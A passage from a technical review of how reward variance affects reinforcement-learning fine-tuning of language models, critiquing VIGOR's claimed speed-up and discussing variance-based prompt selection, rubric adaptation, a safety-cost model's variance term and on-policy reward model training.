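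The theory again relies on the lower bound. Jiang and colleagues quote it correctly, but then derive a speed-up by setting the training time equal to a constant times v^(−1/3). They also assume that reward variance across prompts follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Rewards of 1 and −1 can't have a variance above 1, so the speed-up can't keep growing with each extra stage, although the formula implies that it does.

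Even if the formula is correct, it doesn't explain the measured speed-up. With VIGOR's default settings and the most favourable Pareto distribution, it gives a speed-up of at most 1.55. The experiments found speed-ups of up to 2.3, and 2.77 in a comparison with 32 responses per prompt.

A simpler explanation, which requires no theorem about training time, is that VIGOR wastes fewer samples. If half of all groups have equal rewards and so produce no update, avoiding them could halve the number of responses needed.

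One limitation of VIGOR is that it tends to give the flattest prompts less attention than GRPO does. If a prompt has a success rate of 1%, two responses include a correct one only about 2% of the time, compared with about 8% for eight responses. Such prompts become learnable only if training on other prompts raises their success rates. The average difficulty of the problems that received samples rose during training, which is some evidence that this happens.

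Two responses also give a crude estimate of variance. Even at a success rate of 50%, where variance is highest, they agree half the time. Jiang and colleagues checked the prompts that received no further samples by drawing eight extra responses to each. Only 7.9% of these prompts had high variance, and they could still be selected in a later pass through the data.

### Selection beyond checked answers

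*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to DPO. It selects the prompts for which a reward model's predicted preferences vary most across pairs of responses. Training on the selected 10% of a human-labelled dataset gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the whole dataset. The half-point lead could easily be chance, as the test has only 805 prompts, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the labels would still be useful.

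Another method for open-ended requests is to change the prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts prompts to the current policy so that responses differ more in their scores on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The paper also describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, which revises the rubrics as the policy improves. Both approaches can create useful variance in scores, as long as the new prompts or criteria still measure something people want.

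### Training reward models for separation and accuracy

A reward model can also learn to separate responses directly. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, train a model of safety costs from human comparisons, and cite the 2025 results on reward variance as a reason to keep its outputs spread out. They add the term

−ζ · Var(C)/H

to the loss, where C is the predicted cost of a recorded sequence of actions, H is the entropy of the preference labels in the batch, and ζ sets the term's weight. A separate margin pushes the predicted costs of unsafe behaviour further above the safety threshold. The full method outperformed earlier ones on benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, but those are control tasks, not language tasks.

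The variance term can make the model less accurate. Its gradient pushes every predicted cost further from the batch average, so it widens mistaken differences along with correct ones. If the model strongly favours the wrong item of a pair, the term can outweigh the human labels and make the error larger.

The total loss also has no minimum unless something else limits the size of the costs. Multiplying all predicted costs by a large number c increases the preference loss at most in proportion to c, while the variance term falls in proportion to c². Normalising the costs before measuring their variance would remove the incentive to inflate their scale, but not the tendency to widen errors.

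Separating rewards more widely can do harm even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a bad response 0.1 points above a good one. Widening the gap to 1 point leaves accuracy unchanged, but the policy moves towards the bad response ten times as fast. The harm-aware accuracy of Shang and colleagues is meant to identify the ranking errors that matter for a given policy, but it also ignores the size of the gaps.

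Training the reward model on the policy's own responses is a more promising way to get both properties. In the 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on such responses had higher on-policy accuracy and twice the reward variance of the one trained on standard comparisons. The extra variance came from labelled differences between responses the policy was likely to produce. But this model's off-policy accuracy was lower, so it may become less reliable as training moves the policy away from its starting point.
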